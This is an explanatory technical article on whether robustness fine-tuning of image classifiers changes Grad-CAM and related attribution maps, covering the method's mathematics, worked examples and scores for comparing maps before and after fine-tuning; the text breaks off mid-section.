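# Does fine-tuning for robustness preserve Grad-CAM and other gradient-based attribution maps, and how can one test it?

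## What Grad-CAM computes and what robust fine-tuning changes

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each of a fixed set of classes. These scores don't show which parts of the picture produced them. Attribution methods address this by computing an attribution map, an array of scores for how much each image region contributed to the model's output, usually drawn as a heatmap. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used of these methods. Robust fine-tuning is further training of an already trained classifier so that noise, blur or deliberate tampering does less harm to its predictions. It changes the network's weights, and the heatmap depends on those weights.

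Suppose a hospital uses a classifier on chest X-rays, and it makes too many errors on grainy scans. Engineers fine-tune it on noisy copies of the images, which improves accuracy on grainy scans and leaves accuracy on clean ones unchanged. A radiologist who is used to the heatmaps then asks whether the model still relies on the same part of the lung. Accuracy can't answer that question, because two models can reach the same correct label from different pixels.

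Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much attribution maps changed during fine-tuning of chest X-ray classifiers, though the fine-tuning was not aimed at robustness. They trained three networks, first with the main body of each frozen and then with its layers free to change, and compared maps from late in each phase. They kept only the 2,430 test images (of 3,354) that all three networks classified correctly both times, so the highlighted areas changed without any change in the predicted label. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the shared highlighted area divided by the combined area averaged 0.69 in DenseNet201, 0.64 in InceptionV3 and 0.38 in ResNet50V2. With LayerCAM, another variant, InceptionV3 ranked first at 0.78, so the ranking of the networks depended on the attribution method.

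### From feature maps to a heatmap

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In late layers the grid is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the older networks VGG and AlexNet) and the patterns are closer to object parts than to edges. The final layers turn the feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a logit contains one derivative for each number the logit depends on, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that number increases.

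In *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the user picks an image, a class $c$ and a layer, normally the last convolutional one, because it still retains position and its patterns are already specific to classes. Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of the $k$-th feature map at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, and $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$.

1. Run the image through the network, and compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
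2. Average that gradient over all positions, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results up, and replace negative values with zero (the function ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

4. Rescale the result so that its values run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the image by blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.

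Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because cells with a negative total probably belong to other classes. When they kept these values, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class. The last step rescales the map and so removes its overall size, which matters when comparing two models. If fine-tuning halved every gradient and changed nothing else, the heatmap would be identical.

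Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, give an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each. They set the gradient to 1 wherever a feature map is active and to 0 elsewhere. If the three maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, their Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest active region dominates the heatmap and the smaller ones nearly vanish, even though each active cell raises the score at the same rate. This is a defect when an image contains several objects of the same class that activate different feature maps.

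Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones. *LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, uses the gradient at each position as that position's weight instead of averaging over the channel, so it also produces usable maps from earlier, finer layers. The input gradient (also called Simple Gradient or Vanilla Gradient) is the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels rather than the feature maps. It shows fine detail but, as Selvaraju and colleagues noted, looks nearly the same for every class.

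Implementations of Grad-CAM do not all compute the same thing. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found some that use the gradient of the softmax probability instead of the logit, as in the original method, and others that use only positive gradients but are still called Grad-CAM. They also ran VGG16 on 10,000 images and found that the weighting factors in Grad-CAM++ are mostly close to one half, which makes it practically the same as Grad-CAM with positive gradients. A comparison of maps before and after fine-tuning has to use the same code for both models, because a difference between implementations could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

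Some networks average their last feature maps over all positions and feed the averages into a single linear layer. In these networks, a channel's Grad-CAM weight for a class is that layer's weight for the class and channel, up to a constant factor that the rescaling removes. Fine-tuning can therefore change the heatmap by altering the feature maps, which the body of the network produces, or the channel weights, which are in the last layer.

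### Kinds of robust fine-tuning

The model before fine-tuning is the reference model. What engineers do to it next depends on the damage they have in mind.

Adversarial fine-tuning continues the training on small worst-case perturbations: changes to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that an algorithm picks because they raise the model's error the most. The usual objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who proposed it for adversarial training in general. For a training set of $n$ images it is:

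$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$\theta$ is the network's weights, $f_\theta$ is the network with those weights, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its label and $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the prediction is wrong. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations $\delta_i$, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than a fixed limit. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the attack raises the loss less. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice the program takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the perturbation back into $\mathcal{S}$ and repeats. The attack therefore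 uses the input gradient, which is one of the attribution maps described above.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, uses ten such steps per image and a limit of 4/255, or four levels on the usual 255-level scale of pixel brightness. The ten steps make training about ten times as expensive. The benchmark compares this classic objective with one called TRADES:

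$$L(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that grows with the difference between the predicted probabilities $f(x)$ for the clean image and $f(x')$ for its perturbed copy. Neither objective contains a term that keeps the new model's map similar to the old one's. Both constrain the model's outputs, so the map can change as long as the outputs satisfy the objective.

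Corruption fine-tuning is closer to the hospital's case. It continues training on images with blur, noise or similar everyday damage that is not optimised to fool the model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and exchanges information among them through weights called attention. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at three strengths. They call the procedure adversarial, although it involves no attack. The model trained on the strongest blur improved from 64.9% to 75.3% accuracy on new blurred images. Accuracy on undamaged images hardly changed. Training on blur did not protect against noise, or the reverse.

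Engineers may also want a fine-tuned model to remain accurate under distribution shift, when images come from a different source than its training data, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs. This depends heavily on how many of the weights they update. Head-only fine-tuning, or linear probing, trains just the final linear layer, while full fine-tuning trains every layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten shifts. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the training set (85% against 83%) but less accurate on the shifted ones (59% against 66%). They attribute this to the features and the head changing at the same time. Training changes the features much more for inputs like the training data than for other inputs, and the new head fits only the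 changed features. They propose training the head first and then the whole network. This gained about ten points over full fine-tuning on shifted images and changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

Kumar and colleagues measured features and accuracy, not heatmaps, but the distinction between head-only and full fine-tuning also applies to Grad-CAM. Head-only fine-tuning leaves the feature maps unchanged, so only the channel weights can alter a Grad-CAM result. Full fine-tuning can alter both, and it was also the best protocol overall in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. An engineer who wants robustness therefore has good reason to choose the option that allows the map to change most. That benchmark doesn't show whether the map does change, because it judges its 1,440 training configurations by accuracy, as most work on robustness does.

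### Three meanings of "preserved"

The radiologist asked whether the map stays the same after fine-tuning. A colleague might care more about whether it is as good, and an engineer about whether it is as stable. For the same class, layer and method, let $M_0(x)$ be the reference model's map for image $x$ and $M_1(x)$ the fine-tuned model's map.

| Question | Name | What one compares |
|---|---|---|
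| Is the map the same? | Map agreement | $M_0(x)$ with $M_1(x)$ |
| Is it as good? | Map quality | $M_0(x)$ and $M_1(x)$, each with an outside standard |
| Is it as stable? | Input stability | $M_1(x)$ with $M_1(x+\delta)$, and $M_0(x)$ with $M_0(x+\delta)$ |

The outside standard may be an object mask, which marks the object's pixels, or a pixel-removal test, which measures how much performance falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. In the last row, $\delta$ is any small perturbation of the image, such as slight noise.

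Robust fine-tuning can improve Grad-CAM maps without preserving them. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and classifies a picture by finding the class name whose vector lies closest. Their fine-tuning pushed the vector of each perturbed image towards the one that the original model gave the clean image, with the aim of keeping the outputs close to the original ones. They scored the maps with the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of the heatmap falls inside the object's mask. Grad-CAM's score rose from 51.0% to 74.0% on a set of 12,419 images, so the peak moved from outside the object to inside it in at least 2,800 of them.

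An unchanged quality score also doesn't prove that the maps from before and after fine-tuning agree. When Gong and colleagues put a newly trained linear classifier on top of the image encoder, Grad-CAM scored 33.3% without the adversarial fine-tuning and 33.6% with it. Two sets of maps can score nearly the same even if they hit the object in different pictures or at different spots within it.

Maps can also agree but be poor, when fine-tuning preserves an existing fault. Suppose the hospital's reference model produced heatmaps that highlighted a text label in the corner of the scan. If a fine-tuned model produces the same heatmaps, they agree perfectly with the reference maps but don't match a mask of the lungs. They may still be faithful, because faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the model uses, whether or not the map looks sensible to people. If the classifier does rely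 on the label, a map that highlights the label is correct, and the classifier needs repair.

A fine-tuned model's map can be stable without agreeing with the reference model's map. For example, it might highlight the left lung in a clean scan and in every grainy copy of it, while the reference model's map highlighted the right lung. The opposite failure would be easy for the hospital to miss. If it compares the two models only on clean scans, it may find close agreement and never learn that the new map shifts as soon as grain appears, which is the condition the hospital fine-tuned for.

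The attention analysis by Gao and colleagues measures stability. Within each model, they compared how evenly attention spreads over a clean image and over its damaged copy. The difference was largest in the original model for blur, while fine-tuning seemed to change it less for noise. The measure does not record where attention falls, so attention could move to different patches without changing it. Because each comparison is within one model, it also cannot show whether the fine-tuned transformer attends to the same patches of a clean image as the original did.

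## How a change of weights changes the map

To separate the effect of new channel weights on a Grad-CAM map from the effect of new feature maps, it helps to work with the signed map, which is the weighted sum of feature maps before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest. For one image and one class, let $\alpha_k$ and $A^k$ be the weight and the feature map of channel $k$ in the reference model, and $\alpha'_k$ and $A'^k$ the same quantities after fine-tuning. The signed maps are $S=\sum_k\alpha_kA^k$ and $S'=\sum_k\alpha'_kA'^k$, and they differ by:

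$$S'-S=\underbrace{\sum_k(\alpha'_k-\alpha_k)\,A^k}_{\text{weight part}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\alpha'_k\,(A'^k-A^k)}_{\text{feature part}}$$

The weight part is the change that would result from applying the new weights to the old feature maps. The feature part is the rest of the change. An equally correct split pairs the weight change with the new feature maps and the feature change with the old weights, and it gives somewhat different numbers. Pairing each change with the average of the other factor's old and new values gives an exact split that doesn't depend on which factor is changed first.

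All of this assumes that channel $k$ has the same role in both models. That assumption is reasonable after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the reference model's weights. It fails for two networks trained from different random seeds, where channel 17 of one has no particular relation to channel 17 of the other. Their finished maps can still be compared, but the split isn't meaningful.

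### What a new head can change

Head-only fine-tuning leaves every feature map unchanged, so the feature part is zero. The value of the signed map at a cell is the sum of the activations there, each multiplied by its channel's weight. A new head can therefore raise one cell above another only if their activations differ. A cell where every channel is zero stays at zero with any head, so if no channel in the hospital's network is active at a faint lesion, head-only fine-tuning cannot make Grad-CAM highlight it.

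Within those limits, a new head can change the map a great deal. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained new heads on them with two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, depends on the softmax probability of the correct class. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The heads trained with binary cross-entropy gave maps that located objects better across a range of attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, even though the features were identical and the head held less than a tenth of the model's parameters. This result concerns map quality, but it implies that the maps themselves differed.

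### The average of the map

In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, there is a simple relation between the map and the logit. Let $w_k^c$ be the linear layer's weight for class $c$ and channel $k$, and $b^c$ its bias, a constant that it adds to the logit. Then:

$$y^c=\sum_k w_k^c\Big(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Big)+b^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\Big(\sum_k w_k^cA^k_{ij}\Big)}_{M^c_{ij}}+b^c$$

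$M^c$ is the signed map with the linear layer's weights as channel weights, and its average over all cells is the logit minus the bias. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, derive a gradient of $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell for this kind of network. Grad-CAM's own weights thus give a map $Z$ times smaller, whose values sum to the logit minus the bias. When the linear layer has a separate weight for each position, Grad-CAM averages those weights and its map no longer sums to that value.

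A ResNet-50, a common network of this type, normally has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. The logit and the bias together determine the average of the 49 cell values, but not their arrangement.

Some changes to the weights don't affect the heatmap. Changing the bias $b^c$ is one, since $b^c$ doesn't appear in $M^c$. Fine-tuning that altered only these biases could turn many dog predictions into cat predictions without changing the heatmap of either class. Someone who always looks at the map of the predicted class would still see a different map, which is a good reason to compare maps for a fixed class. Multiplying all the head's weights by the same positive number changes the model's confidence, but it changes only the overall size of the map, which the rescaling removes.

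Changes to a channel's activations and to its Grad-CAM weight can also cancel. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) describes how a ReLU network still computes the same function if one multiplies the weights leading into a unit by a positive factor and divides the weights leading out of it by the same factor. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to convolutional and pooling layers, as long as no normalisation layer intervenes. In Grad-CAM, this rescaling multiplies the channel's activations by the factor and divides its weight by it, so their product stays the same. The two parts of the split above are then large but cancel. For example, if a channel with weight 1 and a peak of 8 becomes a channel with weight ½ and a peak of 16, the weight part at the peak is −4 and the feature part is +4. A normalisation layer, which brings each channel to a standard mean and spread,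 removes the scale of the filter before it, so rescaling that filter doesn't change the feature map.

### Equal predictions, different maps

A small example shows the reverse case, where the predictions stay the same and the map does not. Take a network with two classes, no biases, and two channels on a grid of 2 by 2 cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

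Channel 1 averages 2 and channel 2 averages 1. The cat class has weights (1, 0) and the dog class has (0, 1), so their logits are 2 and 1. We then add 3 to each class's weight on channel 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat weights | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Dog weights | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Logits (cat, dog) | 2, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Probability of cat | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cat map: top left, bottom right | 8, 0 | 8, 12 |
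| Dog map: top left, bottom right | 0, 4 | 0, 16 |
| Cat map minus dog map: top left, bottom right | 8, −4 | 8, −4 |

The probability of cat is still 0.73, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the hottest cell of the cat map has moved from the top left to the bottom right. For any input, the new weights add the same amount to both logits, so the two models give identical predicted probabilities on any test set, even though their maps can differ.

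Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, give the general rule that adding a constant $\delta$ to every class's weight on one channel adds $\delta$ times that channel's feature map to every class's heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the predictions, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged, but can make the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels almost anything. An input-gradient map of the class score therefore has the same ambiguity as Grad-CAM, but an input-gradient map of the loss does not.

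Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, took a pretrained VGG19, summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, and added ten times that sum to every logit. The altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original, but its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the top left corner in each of their examples, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent heads for one frozen network and explained the same class for each head with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network layer by layer. In a test on a grid of several images, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the correct image with one head and 11.9% with the other.

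These examples are constructed, and ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to produce such a shift. For one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_k^c$ is $(p_c-t_c)\bar A^k$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability, $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\bar A^k$ is the channel's average. Both $p_c$ and $t_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes a channel's mean weight over the classes. The same is true of adversarial training and TRADES, because their losses depend on the logits only through softmax. However, optimisers such as Adam can change the mean because they scale the step for each weight separately, and a freshly initialised head starts from a different mean than the old one. Even with a fixed mean weight, full fine-tuning can alter what all the class maps have in common,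 because the feature maps change.

### Maps of logit differences

Subtracting the dog map from the cat map removes whatever the new weights added to both, as the last row of the table shows. The resulting map explains why the model favours cat over dog, not why the cat logit is high. Its average is the difference between the two logits, which is 1 in the example. That difference alone determines the probability of cat, $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$.

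Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove this for any number of classes. They call the difference maps ContrastiveCAMs and build them from HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's method, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and coincides with Grad-CAM when the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer. Adding any matrix at all to every class's map leaves the predictions and the difference maps as they were. For a network without biases, and with a bar for the average over cells, the differences between class $c$ and the other classes determine its probability:

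$$p_c=\Big(\sum_{c'}\exp\big(-\overline{M^c-M^{c'}}\big)\Big)^{-1}$$

The subtraction has to come before Grad-CAM drops negative values and rescales. Rescaling the two maps in the example first would bring back the ambiguity, because the difference at the top left would be 1 before the change and 0.67 after it.

Setpal and Liu call the difference maps unique, but they are unique only among models whose maps differ by a shared matrix. Two models with different difference maps can still give the same probability, because the probability fixes only the maps' averages. For example, a difference map with 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere also averages 1. In a network with average pooling and a linear head, a change in the difference map means that some cells now contribute differently to the decision between the two classes, whereas an ordinary map can change even when those contributions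 stay the same.

With a thousand classes, one also has to decide what to subtract. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed subtracting the mean weight over all classes, so that an input which helps every class equally scores zero. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to the class's logit minus a baseline, and tests three baselines: the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and a smooth approximation to the largest. It compares the resulting maps with ordinary Grad-CAM maps on four networks trained on ImageNet, with all maps scaled from 0 to 1. With the mean as baseline, the average squared difference per pixel was below 0.001 in all four networks. With the largest other logit, it was about 0.09 in three of them and 0.03 in the fourth. In ordinary networks, the part of the map that all classes share, and that could drift, thus seems to be very small. This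 fits the argument about gradients above, especially since weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights, pulls the mean weight towards zero.

Fine-tuning a network to produce misleading maps has a different effect. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks for one epoch with an extra loss term that pushed the heatmap to the border of the image. In ResNet-50, the average squared difference between old and new maps was 0.232 for Grad-CAM and 0.057 for the version with the mean baseline, which suggests that much of the change was common to all classes. In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the baseline didn't help (0.111 against 0.115).

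Taking the gradient of the softmax probability instead of the logit, as some implementations of Grad-CAM do, also amounts to a contrast:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=p_c\sum_{c'}p_{c'}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\frac{\partial y^{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

This is why the softmax-based maps of Lerma and Lucas's altered network did not change. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that the two most probable classes of an image had similar logit maps but almost complementary softmax maps. However, softmax maps weight each rival class by its predicted probability, so when there are more than two classes, a new bias from fine-tuning is enough to change the map. Subtracting the largest rival logit has a similar problem if fine-tuning changes which rival is largest. Subtracting the logit of a named rival class, or the mean logit of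 all the other classes, makes the same comparison in both models.

### Maps that come out empty

Grad-CAM sometimes returns a blank map, usually because no cell of the signed map is above zero and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. In a network with average pooling and a linear head, this can happen only if the logit is no greater than its bias, because a positive average requires at least one positive cell.

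Shifting all the weights by the same amount can blank the Grad-CAM maps without changing the predictions. In the example, subtracting 2 from all four of the original weights changes the logits to −4 and −5, but the probability of cat is still 0.73. The cat map now has −8 at the top left and bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its map is blank for cat, and the same happens for dog. Oh and Noh call this sign collapse. The cat-minus-dog map still has the values 8 and −4.

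In other architectures, averaging the gradients contributes. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) points out that a negative channel weight makes the whole feature map negative, most strongly where the channel is most active, which makes a negative total more likely. The activation function can also matter. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) reports lost signal in two networks that use StarReLU, which allows negative activations, and proposes dropping the negative values from each feature map before summing the maps.

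A map can also look blank because its positive values are tiny. Programs add a small constant to the denominator when they rescale a map, to avoid dividing by zero, and if the map's values are smaller than that constant, they stay near zero. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found Grad-CAM prone to this problem. It is especially likely in implementations that use the softmax gradient, because that gradient vanishes as the predicted probability approaches 1.

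The signed map shows which of these happened, so it is worth saving for both models. Dropping negative values can hide a difference between the models, since two blank maps are identical even if the signed maps they came from are completely different. Dropping them does help for locating an object, because Selvaraju and colleagues found that keeping them raised the localisation error by 15.3%.

### Depth of fine-tuning: the QR code benchmark

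In *CAMBench-QR*, Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia (2025) tested how much the map changes as more layers are fine-tuned, using a task where the location of every relevant part is known. They generated images with QR codes and lookalikes without them, such as checkerboards, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell them apart. A QR code has three large squares in its corners, called finder patterns, and thin lines of alternating modules between them, called timing lines. The measurements are shares of the total value of the heatmap from EigenGrad-CAM, a Grad-CAM variant that keeps only the dominant pattern in the gradient-weighted feature maps.

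| Layers trained | On finder patterns | On timing lines | Outside the QR code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| Head and last block | 0.349 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| Head and last two blocks | 0.355 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Whole network | 0.360 | 0.034 | 0.045 |

Accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout, so it did not reflect these differences. Most of the change came from unfreezing the last block. Unfreezing deeper layers as well barely increased the map's share on the finder patterns, but its share outside the code grew almost fourfold. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend unfreezing only the last block.

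They used ordinary cross-entropy rather than robust fine-tuning, and they measured how well the maps match the parts of a QR code rather than how well two models' maps agree. Their numbers still set a minimum on how much the maps differ. If the share on the finder patterns rises from 0.135 to 0.349, then on average at least a fifth of the heatmap's total value is in a different place than with head-only training. Between the last-block model and the fully fine-tuned one, the minimum is only about 4%, though the true figure could be much larger.

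The size of the effect also depends on the attribution method. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, training the last block more than doubled EigenGrad-CAM's share on the finder patterns but raised XGrad-CAM's only from 0.265 to 0.281. Grad-CAM's share would have changed just as little, because the two methods give the same map when only average pooling and a linear layer follow the feature map. XGrad-CAM averages the gradient with more weight on active cells, but in this case the gradient is the same at every cell, so the weighting has no effect. The two methods also had identical scores in Oh and Noh's tests on ResNet-50.

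The absolute values are somewhat uncertain. In their main comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues report that plain last-block training puts a share of between 0.012 and 0.055 of the attribution outside the code, depending on the method. They also tested a penalty on attribution outside the code, and with the penalty's strength at zero, which should amount to the same training, they report a share of 0.20.

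## Measuring how similar two maps are

The QR code benchmark gave only a minimum for how much the maps differed, because heat can move around within a finder pattern without changing that pattern's share of the total heat. A more direct measure compares the two maps cell by cell on each image, computes a score, and averages the scores over the images. Several scores are in use, and which of two models appears to have changed more can depend on the score chosen.

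### What to hold fixed

A score of map agreement should reflect only the change in weights, so both models have to receive the same image, cropped and resized the same way. If the hospital compared the reference model's map of a clean scan with the fine-tuned model's map of a grainy one, the score would measure input stability as well as map agreement. The layer and the attribution method also have to match.

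Both maps need to be computed for the same class, because otherwise a changed prediction would look like a changed map. The simplest choice is the correct class. In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) state their Grad-CAM settings for networks that classify images made from malicious programs. They use the logit of the correct class and the last convolutional layer, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it by bilinear interpolation. They don't compare a model before and after fine-tuning, but anyone who does needs to report the same settings.

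Changing only the statistics stored in a network's normalisation layers can alter its attribution maps. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared maps before and after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model to unlabelled images from a new source. One of the methods tested, BN-Adapt, keeps every learned weight and replaces only the stored means and variances with those of the new images. On an index where 1 means an unchanged map, it scored 0.63 in ResNet-50 and 0.48 in EfficientNet-B3, another convolutional network. Something similar can happen by accident if a program leaves one of the two models being compared in training mode, because its normalisation layers then use the statistics of the current batch.

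The map also has to come from the classifier that makes the prediction. T3A, another method in that benchmark, replaces the last layer's class weights with templates built from the new images. Its maps scored exactly 1.000, but its AUC fell by 0.134. AUC measures how well a model separates the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Bahumanya and colleagues say the maps scored perfectly because the body of the network didn't change. But new class weights normally change a map even if the body doesn't, so the maps probably came from the old last layer and don't explain the adapted predictions.

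Both models' maps need to be rescaled in the same way, and even then the rescaling affects the result. Suppose a signed map has the values 10, 6, 2, 0 and 0, and fine-tuning changes only the last, to 20. When each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first three values drop from 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, although those cells contribute as much to the logit as before. The alternative is to divide each map by its sum, making it a probability distribution. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) does this to compare models' maps with records of where people look, and notes that the conversion determines which properties of a map are kept in the comparison. For instance, evidence against the class is lost, because a probability can't be negative.

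Enlarging the maps adds pixels but no information. A 7 by 7 map enlarged to 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, all computed from 49 numbers. Treating those pixels as independent observations would make almost any correlation look statistically significant.

### Images that both models classify correctly

Researchers often compare maps only on images that both models classify correctly. If the fine-tuned model now gets an image wrong, its map for the correct class describes a class it no longer predicts, so a change in that map is unsurprising. The radiologist asked about changes that accuracy doesn't reveal, and those occur on images that both models get right.

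Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) don't apply this filter in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They pruned networks for chest X-rays and skin images, removing up to 95% of the weights, and compared the resulting Grad-CAM maps with those of the unpruned networks. Their average covers every condition present in an image, whether or not the pruned network still detects it. When they removed the smallest weights, map agreement and predictive performance collapsed at about the same level of pruning. The average doesn't show whether the maps also changed in the cases that the pruned network still got right.

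The filter also has a drawback, which is greatest for robust fine-tuning. Suppose the hospital's reference model classifies 70 of 100 grainy scans correctly and the fine-tuned model classifies 90 correctly. At most 70 scans pass the filter, which removes at least 20 that only the fine-tuned model gets right. The hospital fine-tuned the model to handle these scans, and they are where it has most obviously learned to do something different. The remaining images are easier, so agreement on them probably overstates agreement in general.

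Elangovan and Ting applied a stricter filter in their chest X-ray comparison, keeping only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. InceptionV3 improved most between stages. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965. The images that InceptionV3 classified correctly only in the second stage are therefore missing from the other two networks' results too.

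Confidence can also change even when both models label an image correctly. For example, an image still passes the filter if confidence in tuberculosis rises from 51% to 99% after fine-tuning. Because the class is fixed in advance, one can also compute map agreement for images that fail the filter and report it separately for images that both models get right, only the reference model gets right, only the fine-tuned model gets right, and neither model gets right.

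### Six scores for one pair of maps

Take two rescaled maps of 2 by 2 cells, where $M_0$ comes from the reference model and $M_1$ from the fine-tuned one:

$$M_0=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.6\\0.2&0.0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&1.0\\0.2&0.0\end{pmatrix}$$

The hottest cell was at the top left and is now at the top right. The bottom row is unchanged.

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU). It marks every cell above a threshold $\tau$ in each map, then divides the number of cells marked in both maps by the number marked in at least one:

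$$\mathrm{IoU}_\tau=\frac{|\{i:M_0(i)>\tau\}\cap\{i:M_1(i)>\tau\}|}{|\{i:M_0(i)>\tau\}\cup\{i:M_1(i)>\tau\}|}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, both masks consist of the two upper cells and the IoU is 1. With a threshold of 0.7, each mask contains only its map's hottest cell and the IoU is 0. The result therefore depends on the researcher's choice of threshold. IoU also ignores distance, so at the higher threshold it would be 0 whether the hot spot had moved to the next cell or to the far corner of a large image.

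A fixed threshold produces masks of different sizes, and large masks overlap wherever they lie. Two masks that each cover 80% of an image share at least 60% of it, so their IoU is at least 0.6. Two independent random masks that each cover 20% have an IoU of about 0.11.

Many researchers therefore mark a fixed percentage of the pixels instead. Khalid and colleagues use the hottest 20%. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compares networks trained from ten random seeds, reports results for the hottest 5, 15 and 25%, along with a correlation. This makes the masks equal in size, but the score no longer reflects whether a map has become wider or narrower. The method also fails on nearly blank maps, which Khalid and colleagues often found after heavy pruning. If fewer than 20% of the pixels are above zero, the mask has to include some of the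 zeros, and which ones it includes depends on how the program breaks ties.

Thresholding a map discards every value below the threshold. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), which uses IoU to compare maps with known answers, warns that IoU tends to miss real but weaker signals from secondary objects. If a fine-tuned model started to rely a little on the text label in the corner of the scan, the IoU might not change.

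Pearson correlation uses all the values. With a bar for the mean over cells:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i\big(M_0(i)-\overline{M_0}\big)\big(M_1(i)-\overline{M_1}\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\big(M_0(i)-\overline{M_0}\big)^2\;\sum_i\big(M_1(i)-\overline{M_1}\big)^2}}$$

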